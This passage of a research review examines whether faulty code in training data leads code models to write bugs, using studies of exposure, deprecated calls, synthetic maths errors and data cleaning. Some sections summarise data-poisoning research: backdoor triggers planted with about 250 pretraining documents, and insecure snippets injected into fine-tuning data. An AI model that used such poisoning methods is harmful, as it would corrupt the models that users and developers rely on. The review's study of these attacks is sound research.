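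The lowest token probability favours the fix in every group. Al-Kaswan and colleagues see this as a stable bias toward correct code. They suggest that the model has learned that the fix should be more probable, but that sampling still produces the bug. If they are right, a coding assistant could generate several completions and use the lowest token probability to pick the best one.

But the measure favours the fix in 68% of the pairs when only the fix was in the corpus and in 78% when only the bug was. SmolLM3 and Mellum-4B show the same rise. A pure measure of correctness should give about the same result in both groups, and one distorted by exposure should do worse after exposure to the bug, so neither account predicts the rise.

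The measure ignores every token except the least probable one, and that token is often the same in both versions. In the JCommon line, the model has to predict that the next statement begins with `PathIterator`, and that token may be less probable than either `1` or `2`, the only difference between the bug and the fix. Both versions would then have the same lowest probability.

The counts for one bug type suggest that such ties are common and that the researchers left them out. For pairs in which the fix changed a number, the comparison by geometric mean includes 118 pairs from Mellum's "fix only" group and 158 from its "bug only" group, but the comparison by lowest probability includes only 35 and 21. If ties explain the difference, the comparison by lowest probability omits 70% of these pairs in the "fix only" group and 87% in the "bug only" group, so the 68% and the 78% may describe quite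 different selections of bugs.

In the remaining pairs, the faulty version more often contains the most surprising token, which fits Ray and colleagues' finding that faulty lines tend to be less predictable than corrected ones. This pattern may help locate bugs, but it does not show that the correct line is more probable as a whole, and a model's chance of writing a line depends on the combined probability of all its tokens.

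### Which kinds of bug follow exposure

Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that what a model saw in training mattered much more for some bug types than for others. It hardly mattered for wrong operators, such as `<=` in place of `<`, where all the models they compared favoured the correct operator whichever version was in the corpus.

When the bug was a wrong number, preferences depended heavily on which version the corpus contained. By the geometric mean, Mellum-4B favoured the correct number in 87 of 118 pairs when the corpus contained only the fix, but in 56 of 158 when it contained only the bug. Preferences also reversed for fixes that added an "or" clause to an "if" condition and for fixes that added an argument to a call.

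The surrounding code often determines which operator is right, but it often doesn't determine a number, because a timeout or a number of threads can be any reasonable value. A model that cannot work out the number may have to rely on its memory of the file, and will then write whichever version it remembers. This fits the idea that frequency matters most where a model cannot tell which version is correct. Some of the changed numbers may not have been bugs, such as the number of threads in a test, which one programmer raised from two to five.

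When the bug was a missing or unnecessary exclamation mark, the models favoured the faulty version even if only the fix was in the corpus. Mellum-4B did so in 18 of 23 pairs. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the faulty form may be much more common in code generally. If so, its frequency would have influenced the models more than an exact copy of the fix did. But they did not count the two forms, and 23 pairs is a small sample.

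### The bugs in each group are different bugs

Nobody assigned the bugs to the groups at random, so a difference between groups may come from the bugs themselves. The "bug only" pairs took an average of 14,152 commits to fix, more than twice the average for all pairs and three times the average for the "neither" group.

Like the long-lived bugs that Codex repeated, these bugs may have had more time to spread into copies, or they may have survived because they look right. Long-lived bugs were more predictable even for the small n-gram models that Ray and colleagues trained, so a model that was not trained on the "bug only" pairs might still favour the faulty version more often in those pairs than in the other groups.

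Researchers could check this by running the same four groups through a model trained on a corpus without any of this code. If that model's preference also fell from about 62% to about 44%, the kinds of bugs in the groups would explain the fall. If its preference were the same in every group, the fall in StarCoder2 would be due to exposure. Comparing only bugs with similar lifetimes would be an easier test. Al-Kaswan and colleagues did neither, so the 18-point difference is associated with exposure, but how much of it exposure caused is unknown.

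### Bugs that were not in the corpus

The models wrote more bugs than fixes even in the "neither" group, which contains two thirds of the pairs. This is the strongest evidence that verbatim frequency is not the whole explanation, because an exact copy of the passage cannot have caused those bugs, apart from the few that may have come from sources outside The Stack v2. A model that imitated programmers in general would also write more bugs than fixes on this benchmark, since every pair in it is a human mistake.

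Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe most of these pairs as genuinely unseen code patterns. That claim is too strong, because the search looked for each bug along with enough surrounding code to make 99 characters. A short line such as `if (name != null) {` could occur thousands of times in the corpus, but the search would miss it if the neighbouring lines were different. It would also miss the same mistake with other variable names. Pattern frequency and conditional frequency therefore both remain possible causes.

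Searching for near-copies would narrow the gap. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), an audit of 83 software engineering benchmarks, did this for the first StarCoder model's training data. A program flagged likely duplicates among 46 million Python, Java and C/C++ files, and people checked them by hand. Unlike a Bloom filter of exact strings, this method can find a copy with a renamed variable.

### Files that a model knows by heart

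Exact copies do matter when a model has memorised a file. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) tested nine base models on Defects4J, the collection of Java faults that Guo and colleagues also used, and on four other benchmarks. About 80% of the projects in Defects4J are in The Stack. For comparison, the researchers collected files from popular repositories created in 2024, which most of the models are unlikely to have seen.

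They measured how predictable each benchmark file was to each model, using only the corrected version. At regular points in the file, they also gave the model as much of the preceding text as would fit in its context window and checked whether it produced exactly the next five tokens.

| Model | Perplexity, Defects4J | Perplexity, new Java files | Five tokens correct, Defects4J | Five tokens correct, new Java files |
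|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B | 1.16 | 2.34 | 82% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.46 | 2.46 | 64% | 50% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.79 | 2.34 | 51% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.70 | 2.80 | 51% | 41% |

CodeGen had clearly memorised much of the benchmark. When Ramos and colleagues gave it the beginning of a function that replaces several pieces of text at once, it wrote the rest exactly as in the corrected file, including the programmer's comments and the check for missing entries that fixed the bug. The newer models show a smaller gap, some of which may be due to differences between old and new projects.

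This could help explain why a small CodeGen model wrote fewer known bugs than fixes on Defects4J but about twice as many bugs as fixes on ManySStuBs4J. If the CodeGen models had memorised the corrected Defects4J files, they would tend to reproduce the fixes. But Ramos and colleagues tested a larger CodeGen model. Their measurements also cannot establish which version of a file it had memorised, because the two versions are nearly identical. If a fix changed one token in a 3,000-token file, and the model gave that token a probability of 1% instead of 90%, the file's average negative log-probability would rise by only 0.0015. A model that had memorised the faulty file would therefore score almost as well on the corrected one. The researchers acknowledge this and point to the cases in which models wrote out a corrected file exactly.

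### Outdated function calls as a test of pattern frequency

A better test of pattern frequency would use code that occurs thousands of times with different variable names, such as calls to outdated library functions. When developers deprecate a library function, they advise programmers to stop using it and usually offer a replacement. The machine-learning library PyTorch once had a function, `torch.lstsq`, for fitting a line to data. Its developers deprecated it in June 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A deprecated call isn't a bug as long as the function still works, but the case is similar because a model can write either the old call or the newer one.

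Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of deprecated calls and their replacements from eight Python libraries. With a code search service, they found 9,022 functions in public repositories that used a deprecated call and 19,103 that used a replacement. They gave seven models the lines before each call and had them continue with greedy decoding. Most completions used some other function. Of those that used either version, 25% to 37% used the deprecated one, depending on the model.

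Those rates are close to the 32% of functions in the code search that used the deprecated call, but they also depend on the mix of prompts. The researchers turned every function they found into a prompt, so 32% of the prompts came from outdated code. The models tended to continue each prompt as its programmer had. They chose the deprecated call 70% to 90% of the time after outdated code and only 9% to 18% of the time after up-to-date code. If the two kinds of prompt had been equally common, the largest CodeGen model's overall rate would have been about 48% instead of 34%.

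The total count of each call therefore predicts very little about any particular completion. The completion depends on conditional frequency, which is how often each version follows code like the code in the prompt. The prompts contained many clues to which version came next. In one example from the paper, a line shortly before the call to `torch.linalg.lstsq` checks that the installed PyTorch is at least version 1.9.0, the release that deprecated the older function. Wang and colleagues also compared the names of variables and functions in outdated and up-to-date code for the same pair of calls, and found an average overlap of only about 27%.

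Results for individual libraries show the same pattern. The table compares how often the functions in the code search used a deprecated call with how often the models did. The middle column shows how similar the outdated and up-to-date code was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first column of figures is approximate because the paper's counts for the libraries don't quite add up to its totals.

| Library | Deprecated share in the code search | Similarity of the surrounding code | Deprecated share in completions, range over models |
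|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 14% | 0.09 | 30–50% |
| NumPy | 16% | 0.06 | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 24% | 0.08 | under 25% |
| seaborn | 40% | 0.05 | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 42% | 0.13 | 50–70% |
| scikit-learn | 45% | 0.06 | under 20% |
| Pandas | 50% | 0.19 | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 61% | 0.67 | 40–100% |

Libraries with more deprecated calls in the code search tend to have more in the completions, but this would happen even if the models only followed the prompts, because those libraries also had more outdated prompts. The exceptions, scikit-learn and SciPy, are more informative. In scikit-learn, 45% of the functions used a deprecated call, but the models did so less than 20% of the time. In SciPy, the models used deprecated calls two to three times as often as the programmers did.

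Wang and colleagues think the surrounding code explains much of the variation. When PyTorch's developers moved functions such as `lstsq`, they changed the name but not how programmers use them, so the code before the old call often looks just like the code before the new one. The models chose the deprecated call in 50% to 70% of cases, more often than it appeared in the code search. The search probably included more recent code than the models had learned from, so the old names may have been more common in their training data. When the prompt gives no sign of the PyTorch version, a model has to rely mostly on how common each name was in that data.

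## What happens when frequency and correctness are varied on purpose?

When researchers vary the share of wrong examples given to a model, its output largely reproduces that share. In the most careful of these experiments, which used mathematics problems, correct solutions had a modest advantage over errors that followed no pattern, but usually had none over an error that followed a consistent rule. Fewer experiments use code, and most of those inject security flaws rather than ordinary bugs.

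Al-Kaswan and colleagues could not change the corpus, so the bugs in it also differed from the bugs not in it in other ways, such as how long they had survived. An experimenter can keep the problems the same and change only how often an error appears or what kind of error it is.

### Problems solved both correctly and wrongly

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One type of problem asks for an expression to be simplified:

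```
3 * (2x + 5) - 4x  =  6x + 15 - 4x  =  2x + 15   (correct)
3 * (2x + 5) - 4x  =  6x + 15 - 4x  =  2x + 11   (random error)
3 * (2x + 5) - 4x  =  6x + 5 - 4x   =  2x + 5    (consistent false rule)
```

In one corpus, every wrong solution contained a random slip like the `11`. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets. Correct and wrong solutions were equally common in both corpora, so any difference in results would have to come from the kind of error.

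### Why a pure frequency-matcher scores 50%

To see which solution a model favours, Krestnikov gives it the problem and computes the probability of the correct solution and of every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written. There were 12 possible random errors per problem on average. The aggregate share is the correct solution's part of the total:

```
share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong_i))
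```

A model that only matched frequencies would score exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions were possible. If it had memorized which wrong solution it had seen, it would give that one a probability of 0.5 and the correct one 0.5. If it had learned only that half of all solutions contain some error, it might spread 0.5 over the 12 possible wrong solutions, at about 0.04 each, leaving 0.5 for the correct one.

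Comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution would be misleading. Because 0.5 is much larger than 0.04, the frequency-matcher would appear to favor the correct solution every time.

The same problem may affect research on bugs. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared each fix with only one bug, so StarCoder2-7B's slight preference for fixes that were not in its corpus could partly come from the model spreading probability over several possible mistakes.

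### Random errors and consistent ones

In models with 86 million parameters, the correct solutions had an aggregate share of 59.0% against random errors but only 48.8% against the consistent false rule. Solutions that followed the false rule were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the correct ones had a share of 49.3%, so the models favored neither rule by much.

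Even 59% is a small advantage, because a model that sampled from these solutions would write a wrong one 41% of the time, compared with 50% for pure imitation. The usual comparison with a single error favoured the correct solution in 87% of problems, which would have suggested a much stronger preference.

Models with 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters scored 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1% against random errors. A model that has not learned the arithmetic gives some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training, and all of these lower its score, so the low scores don't show that the models favored errors. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors, the largest scored 99.7% and the smallest only 64.1%.

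The kind of error also affected what the models wrote. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of 500 test problems after training with random errors, and 35.5% after training with the false rule. Greedy decoding may explain part of this gap, because it can pick the correct answer when no single error is more likely.

### More errors than correct solutions

When errors follow one consistent rule, the version a model prefers depends largely on frequency. In Krestnikov's tests, the smallest models preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed it, and in 90% when 80% did. Each solution had only one wrong version, so these results cannot be explained by probability being divided among several wrong versions.

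The 72% reflects how reliably a very small model detected which version was more common, and none of these percentages is an error rate. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would give the false solution a probability of 0.6 in the first case, so it would rank that solution higher in every pair.

For random errors, Krestnikov gave each problem one, two or four different wrong solutions and trained models with 86 million parameters.

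| Wrong solutions per correct one | Score of a pure frequency-matcher | Correct share, all problems | Correct share, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

Adding errors to the training data lowered the share of correct solutions, but that share stayed above what frequency alone would give. Krestnikov concludes that the preference for correct solutions does not shrink as errors multiply, but does not claim that it grows. With four wrong solutions for every correct one in the training data, sampling would still produce a wrong solution about 64% of the time.

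### Larger models and predictable errors

Krestnikov also found the contrast between random and consistent errors in larger models with a different architecture, when they were tested on problems held back from training.

A third kind of error looks varied but is predictable. The wrong answer is the correct product plus one of ten fixed amounts, and the last digit of a number in the problem determines which. The table gives the share that was correct in each case, for solutions of equal length.

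| Parameters | Random errors | One consistent rule | Errors predictable from a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 2.16 billion | 54.5% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

Making the errors predictable removed the advantage of the correct solutions, but it's less clear that the models came to favor the errors. In the 474-million-parameter models, the correct solution was still about twice as probable as the wrong one produced by the hidden pattern. The correct solution's share fell below 50% because the models also assigned probability to other wrong solutions, which may reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic. Krestnikov could not separate this uncertainty from a preference for the errors.

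One consistent rule did lose to the correct solutions. It added the same fixed amount to the first product in every problem and left the later steps correct. The correct share against this rule was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper argued that models favour correct solutions because a true rule compresses the data better than a collection of errors. If so, the preference should grow as the false system becomes more complicated. The main evidence was an experiment in which the errors came from two false rules instead of one, chosen at random for each problem. The share of pairs in which the models preferred the correct solution to a single error rose from 47% to 79%.

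In the latest version, the aggregate share for the same models is 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. The apparent preference arose because the probability of a wrong answer was split between two wrong versions. Krestnikov withdrew the claims that the preference grows with the complexity of the errors, that models do worse than chance against consistent errors, and that they prefer correct solutions at every size. Compression is still in the paper's title, but the paper presents it only as a possible interpretation.

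### Would the same happen with code?

Some simple bugs resemble the consistent false rule. For example, writing `i <= n` instead of `i < n` in a loop over an array changes the correct code in the same way each time. A wrong variable name seems closer to a random error, because it depends on which other variables the function contains.

If the resemblance held, a model trained on equal numbers of faulty and correct loops would write each about half the time, but one trained on equal numbers of wrong and right variable names would choose the right name somewhat more often. Removing faulty code would then matter most for repeated mistakes such as the off-by-one loop, because training would not favour the correct version.

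This is only an analogy, and Krestnikov's results give reasons to doubt it. The rule most like an off-by-one error always added a fixed amount, and correct solutions beat it. Wrong variable names are also often predictable. In the bugs from JCommon, Gephi and Netty, the programmer had repeated a name from nearby code where a different one belonged. A model can learn to predict such a slip from the preceding lines, much as it could predict the wrong answers that depended on a digit.

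Faulty code may also conflict with the code around it more than a false rule of algebra does. A loop that runs one step too far can crash the program, and a test elsewhere in the file may contain the correct result. Krestnikov tried something similar by adding tasks whose results depended on the falsely solved problems. The preference for the correct solution rose from 47% to 71% of pairs in the smallest models, and from 51% to 61% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share here, so these figures may overstate the effect.

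A direct test would take functions that pass their tests and put each into a corpus twice, once correct and once with a bug. In the first corpus, the bug would always be `<=` in place of `<`. In the second, one variable would be replaced with a random one of the same type. In the third, the replacement would always be the name from the line above. Because there are few possible wrong versions, researchers could compute the aggregate share exactly as in the mathematics experiments, then vary the proportion of faulty copies. If predictability is what matters, the correct versions should have an advantage only in the second corpus, where the replacements are random.

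### Adding insecure code to fine-tuning data

The clearest experiment that varies the amount of faulty code is in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023). Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues fine-tuned two small pretrained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, on short Python snippets with English descriptions, replacing some secure snippets with insecure ones and leaving the descriptions unchanged. Many of the replacements were as small as a simple bug. One changed `smtplib.SMTP_SSL()` to `smtplib.SMTP()`, which sends email without encryption, and another changed two settings so that a program no longer checked a server's name or security certificate.

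The researchers then gave the models 100 new descriptions that could lead to insecure code, and inspected the results by hand. When the fine-tuning data contained no insecure examples, none of the output was insecure. When it contained 20, about 3% of the training set, the models wrote insecure code for 12% to 41% of the relevant descriptions, depending on the model and the type of flaw. A third model, which had no pretraining, did so for 6% to 9%.

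Cotroneo and colleagues varied the number of insecure examples in the fine-tuning data from 5 to 40. In the pretrained models, each additional five raised the rate of insecure output by about 5 percentage points on average, and the highest rate was 81%. Fine-tuning on more faulty code therefore caused more faulty output. The rest of the models' code was about as close to the reference solutions as before, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the change.

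The researchers emphasise how few examples this took, since 40 snippets are less than 6% of the training set. But the training set also includes snippets unrelated to the flaw. For two of the three types of flaw, the dataset contained 73 insecure examples of each type, and the test used 33 descriptions of each. If the descriptions came from those 73 examples, only 40 were left for training, which is the largest number the researchers injected. When they injected all 40, almost every training example of that type may have been insecure.

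The conditional frequency of the flaw could therefore have been close to 100% when its overall share was 5.8%, and about 50% when it was 2.9%. At the 2.9% share, the pretrained models wrote insecure code for 27% to 36% of the descriptions of these two types, somewhat less often than expected from a conditional frequency of about 50%. Output that was simply wrong counted as not insecure, which may explain part of the difference.

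*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment as a simulated attack on fewer than 700 functions, too few to represent the datasets developers normally use. The experiment also tested only fine-tuning, where a few examples can change a model's behaviour quickly. It doesn't show how the same examples would affect a model if they were mixed into trillions of tokens of pretraining data.

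### Ordinary bugs at set rates

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that injects ordinary simple bugs into training code at set rates and counts the same bugs in the output. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) comes closest. It varies the share of wrong examples, both obvious and subtle, in fine-tuning data for coding, finance, health and law. It measures overall performance in each field and harmful behaviour outside it, but not the rate of any particular bug. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) uses fine-tuning data with up to 90% insecure code, but it too measures harmful answers rather than faulty code.

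Other experiments show that wrong programs do not always make worse training data. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) collected the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's solutions to programming-contest problems and used tests to separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones. It then fine-tuned one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 151,251 correct solutions and another on the same number of incorrect ones. On one benchmark, the copy trained on incorrect solutions scored 52.3 and the copy trained on correct solutions scored 47.0. On a second benchmark, the two were almost level, at 15.5 and 15.3.

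The incorrect solutions came from harder problems, which probably explains the result. A single wrong line can make a solution fail a test and count as incorrect, so most of its code may still be good. Training on harder problems could have helped the model more than the mistakes harmed it. Isolating the effect of the mistakes would have required correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, as in Krestnikov's corpora.

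*OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) found that fine-tuning on 500,000 solutions that passed automatically generated tests worked clearly better than fine-tuning on solutions that failed every test, but only marginally better than fine-tuning on a random selection. The paper suggests that selecting by tests also removes unusual problems whose solutions may be correct, which makes the dataset less varied.

These results are for whole programs, so they don't rule out a strong effect on one kind of bug. If a model learned to write `<=` in 5% more of its array loops but became better at choosing algorithms, its benchmark score could still rise.

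### Does the number of bad documents matter, or their share?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed number of bad documents affected larger models about as much as smaller ones, even though larger models are trained on more text. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

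At every model size, 250 bad documents were enough for the attack to work, while 100 were not. The 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many bad examples an attack needed.

The trigger phrase does not appear in the clean data, so adding clean documents never gives the model an example of normal text after the phrase. Gibberish still follows the trigger nearly 100% of the time, even as its share of the corpus falls towards zero. The result therefore does not show that 250 copies of a simple bug could spoil a code model of any size.

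An ordinary bug competes with correct code that appears in almost the same context. If a corpus contains 250 faulty array loops and 10 million correct ones, the model trains on the correct version 40,000 times as often. Adding more code would bring in more correct loops and make the faulty ones an even smaller share.

The result may carry over better to rare code. If a corpus contains 250 faulty calls to an obscure function and 50 correct ones, adding code that never uses the function leaves the faulty calls in the majority. We don't know whether 250 faulty calls would be enough to teach a model the mistake, because the result comes from teaching models to produce gibberish after a special phrase, which is very different from learning a bug.

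Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that trigger too. They did not test whether their triggers would still work after the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

### When the correct code is the rare version

Researchers can also leave the training data alone and write a prompt that makes the common code wrong. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, did this by exchanging the names of two built-in Python functions. Normally `len` gives the length of something and `print` displays it. After the first line below, each name does the other's job:

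```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
    print(len(x))   # common code, wrong here
    len(print(x))   # rare code, correct here
```

The researchers made such prompts from 1,000 functions on GitHub and compared the probabilities that models gave the two versions. Every model they scored this way preferred the common version. In some families of models trained mainly on ordinary text, the larger models preferred it more strongly. When chat models of the time were asked to choose between the two programs, Anthropic's were right in 10% to 18% of cases and OpenAI's in under 4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

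Correct training code is enough to explain these errors. Programmers write `print(len(x))` very often, and it is almost always correct. The models learned this pattern and did not adjust it to the first line of the prompt, so removing buggy code from the corpus would not help.

Some newer models did no better. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) reported scores of 1.65% for GPT-4o mini and 2.80% for GPT-4.1 nano on the version with a choice between two programs. Asking the models to work through the problem in writing before answering raised GPT-4.1 nano's score to 14.35% but barely changed GPT-4o mini's. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained specifically for such reasoning, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test. A capable model can therefore overcome a very strong habit when the prompt contains the necessary information.

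Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, using a small language based on C. They gave models a program and a formal set of rules for running it, and asked for the final values of its variables. In one version they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". In another they replaced the symbols with letters from a rare ancient script. Both versions require a model to follow the supplied rules, but only the swapped symbols have familiar meanings that lead to the wrong answer.

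| Model and programs | Normal symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with written reasoning, short programs | 78% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini, short programs | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short programs | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini, long generated programs | 51% | 23% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long generated programs | 69% | 49% | 26% |

On short programs, with a median of 19 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no difficulty with the exchanged meanings. On long programs, with a median of 794 lines, its accuracy was 23 percentage points lower with exchanged meanings than with unfamiliar symbols. The unfamiliar symbols roughly doubled the number of tokens in a program, which on its own should have made that version harder. The model could follow the new rules in a short program, but it was more likely to revert to the usual meanings when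 it had to apply those rules over hundreds of lines.

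## Does removing faulty code from the training data reduce faults in the output?

Models write less code that a checking tool flags when they are trained without such code. In an experiment on 4.4 million Python functions, removing the flagged code cut the share of flagged output by 63%. But the tool detects few simple bugs, and its warnings about incorrect behaviour fell by only about a third. Filters for pretraining data mostly remove untidy or machine-generated files, and their developers have measured the effect on benchmark scores, not on bugs.

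### Cleaning 4.4 million functions

Improta and colleagues started from about 24 million Python files in The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2. They extracted the functions with a written description, deleted the comments, standardized the code's layout, and left out tests and very long functions. That gave them about 5.5 million pairs of a description and a function. They used 80% of the pairs for training and kept 10% for the final test.

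They then ran Semgrep, a static analyser that searches code for known patterns, with 686 rules for Python. It flagged 219,723 of the 4,413,130 training functions, or 4.98%, and reported syntax errors in another 0.84%. More than half of the issues were departures from good practice, such as opening a file without specifying its character encoding or sending a web request without a time limit.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the full set and another on the 4,156,154 functions that were neither flagged nor broken. Each copy then wrote 551,641 functions from the held-back descriptions, and Semgrep checked the results. The table includes the same model before this fine-tuning. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems with tests.

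| | Before fine-tuning | Full data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a Semgrep warning | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Total warnings | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Functions identical to the programmer's | 3% | 11% | 11% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning did not measurably reduce ability, since the gap on HumanEval was only one or two problems. The warnings also fit the frequency explanation quite well, because both rounds of fine-tuning moved the output's share of flagged functions towards that of the training data. Fine-tuning on data with 4.98% flagged functions lowered the share in the output from 7.09% to 5.85%, and fine-tuning on data with none lowered it to 2.16%. The comparison with the original model is rough, because fine-tuning also taught the model the format of the task. The comparison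 between the two fine-tuned copies is much stronger, because they differ in little except the removed functions.

The pattern was different for syntax errors, which affected 0.84% of the functions in the full fine-tuning set but 7.13% of the functions that the model wrote after fine-tuning on it. Removing the broken functions from the set lowered the model's rate only to 6.68%. Broken code in the fine-tuning data therefore explains few of the model's syntax errors.

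### Which warnings fell most

The total number of warnings fell by 69%, but the reduction varied widely between types. The counts below are approximate because they come from the percentages that Improta and colleagues give for each type.

| Type of warning | Before fine-tuning | Full data | Cleaned data | Change, full to cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 27,830 | 47,880 | 13,760 | −71% |
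| Good practice | 28,580 | 18,390 | 4,620 | −75% |
| Security | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |

Correctness warnings, the type closest to ordinary bugs, fell the least. The model's output had slightly fewer of them before fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on cleaned data. That may be because the original model wrote many functions with syntax errors, and Semgrep may find fewer other problems in such functions.

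The large fall in good-practice warnings may depend on how common the flagged code was in the training data. Python programmers often write `open(path)` and let the system choose the encoding. If most training functions that open a file do this, the flagged version has a high conditional frequency, and removing it changes the usual way to write the line, because only examples that name the encoding remain. A simple bug such as `i <= n` in a loop over an array is usually the rare version of its line, so removing the few faulty examples changes much less.

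A model can also produce a fault more often than it appears in the training data, as happened with maintainability warnings. Only about 1% of training functions had any such warning, and most of the warnings concerned a function that the programmer had named without calling it, as in `return self.is_ready` where the code may need `self.is_ready()`. The model trained on the full data produced almost nine maintainability warnings per 100 functions, though one function can have several. Improta and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to missing parentheses and to "if" statements whose two branches do the same thing. Cleaning the training data still removed most of these faults from the output, so their frequency in the data did matter.

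A missing pair of parentheses can be a real, simple bug. In Python, the condition in `if self.is_ready:` is always true when `is_ready` is a function, because it tests whether the function exists instead of calling it. But if `is_ready` is a stored value, the line is correct. Semgrep checked each function without the rest of its class, which would show whether `is_ready` is a function or a stored value, so an unknown share of these warnings may be about correct code.

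### How many simple bugs can Semgrep recognise?

Of Semgrep's 686 rules, 582 concern security and only 37 concern correctness. A few of the 37 describe simple bugs. One flags code that compares strings with `is` instead of `==`, as in `if role is "admin":`, which can be fixed by changing that one operator. The `is` operator tests whether two values are the same object in memory, so the condition can be false even when the text is identical.

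No such rule could find the JCommon bug, because the faulty line is wrong only in its context. The same is true of most wrong variable names, function names and numbers.

Improta and colleagues also used Semgrep both to clean the data and to judge the output, so the results cover only faults that Semgrep recognises, some of which are harmless. In one example, the models were given a description of a function that produces a column of hashed listing numbers for vehicles. Hashing turns each number into a fixed-length code. The first model used the MD5 method and the second used SHA-256. Semgrep flags MD5 because attackers can construct two inputs with the same code. That matters for passwords and signatures, but both functions matched the description.

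HumanEval provides an independent check because it runs the code. The second copy solved slightly fewer problems than the first, so this test gives no evidence that cleaning made the model's code more correct in general. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so it could easily miss an improvement of a few percentage points.

A better check would use some of the rules to clean the training data and the rest to judge the output. For example, researchers could remove only the functions with security warnings, then count the correctness warnings in the output. If those fell too, the model would have learned something general from better code. If they did not, it would have stopped writing only the patterns removed from its training data, and there would be little reason to expect fewer wrong variable names.

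The experiment also changed only the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek-Coder had already learned from 2 trillion tokens that Improta and colleagues could not inspect, and these may be the source of the flagged code that the model still wrote after fine-tuning on cleaned data. Cleaning the pretraining data as well might reduce the warnings further. But each example probably affects the model more in fine-tuning than in pretraining, so the 63% fall is a poor basis for predicting the effect of filtering the pretraining data.

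### Why rare bugs defeat a good detector

Suppose a company runs a detector for simple bugs on its training code. Karampatsis and Sutton's higher estimate of bug density is one per 1,600 lines, which gives 625 bugs in a million lines. If the detector finds 80% of them, it flags 500 bugs. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,375 correct lines, it raises about 9,994 false alarms. Although the detector classifies about 99% of all lines correctly, fewer than one in 20 of the lines it flags contains a bug.

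That density is probably too high for a single snapshot of the code. The earlier rough estimate for known bugs was one per 24,000 lines. At that density, the same detector would, in a million lines, find 33 bugs and still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

Karampatsis and Sutton mention that Google's code-checking system, Tricorder, requires a false positive rate below 10%. If this means at least nine in ten warnings must be right, a detector that finds 500 bugs per million lines can wrongly flag only about 55 sound lines, or one in 18,000, compared with one in 100 in the example.

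Removing only the flagged line usually breaks the function, so a filter has to remove the whole function or file. The next table shows how much code this removes at one bug per 1,600 lines, if bugs and false alarms are scattered at random.

| What the filter removes | Share that contains a bug | Share that the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.06% | 1% |
| A function of 20 lines | 1.2% | 19% |
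| A file of 200 lines | 12% | 88% |

Even with a perfect detector, filtering would remove 12% of the files, or about 190 lines for every bug. With the imperfect one, it would remove nearly the whole corpus. The actual losses would be smaller because real bugs and false alarms cluster in certain files, but removing a whole file to remove a one-line bug is still very wasteful.

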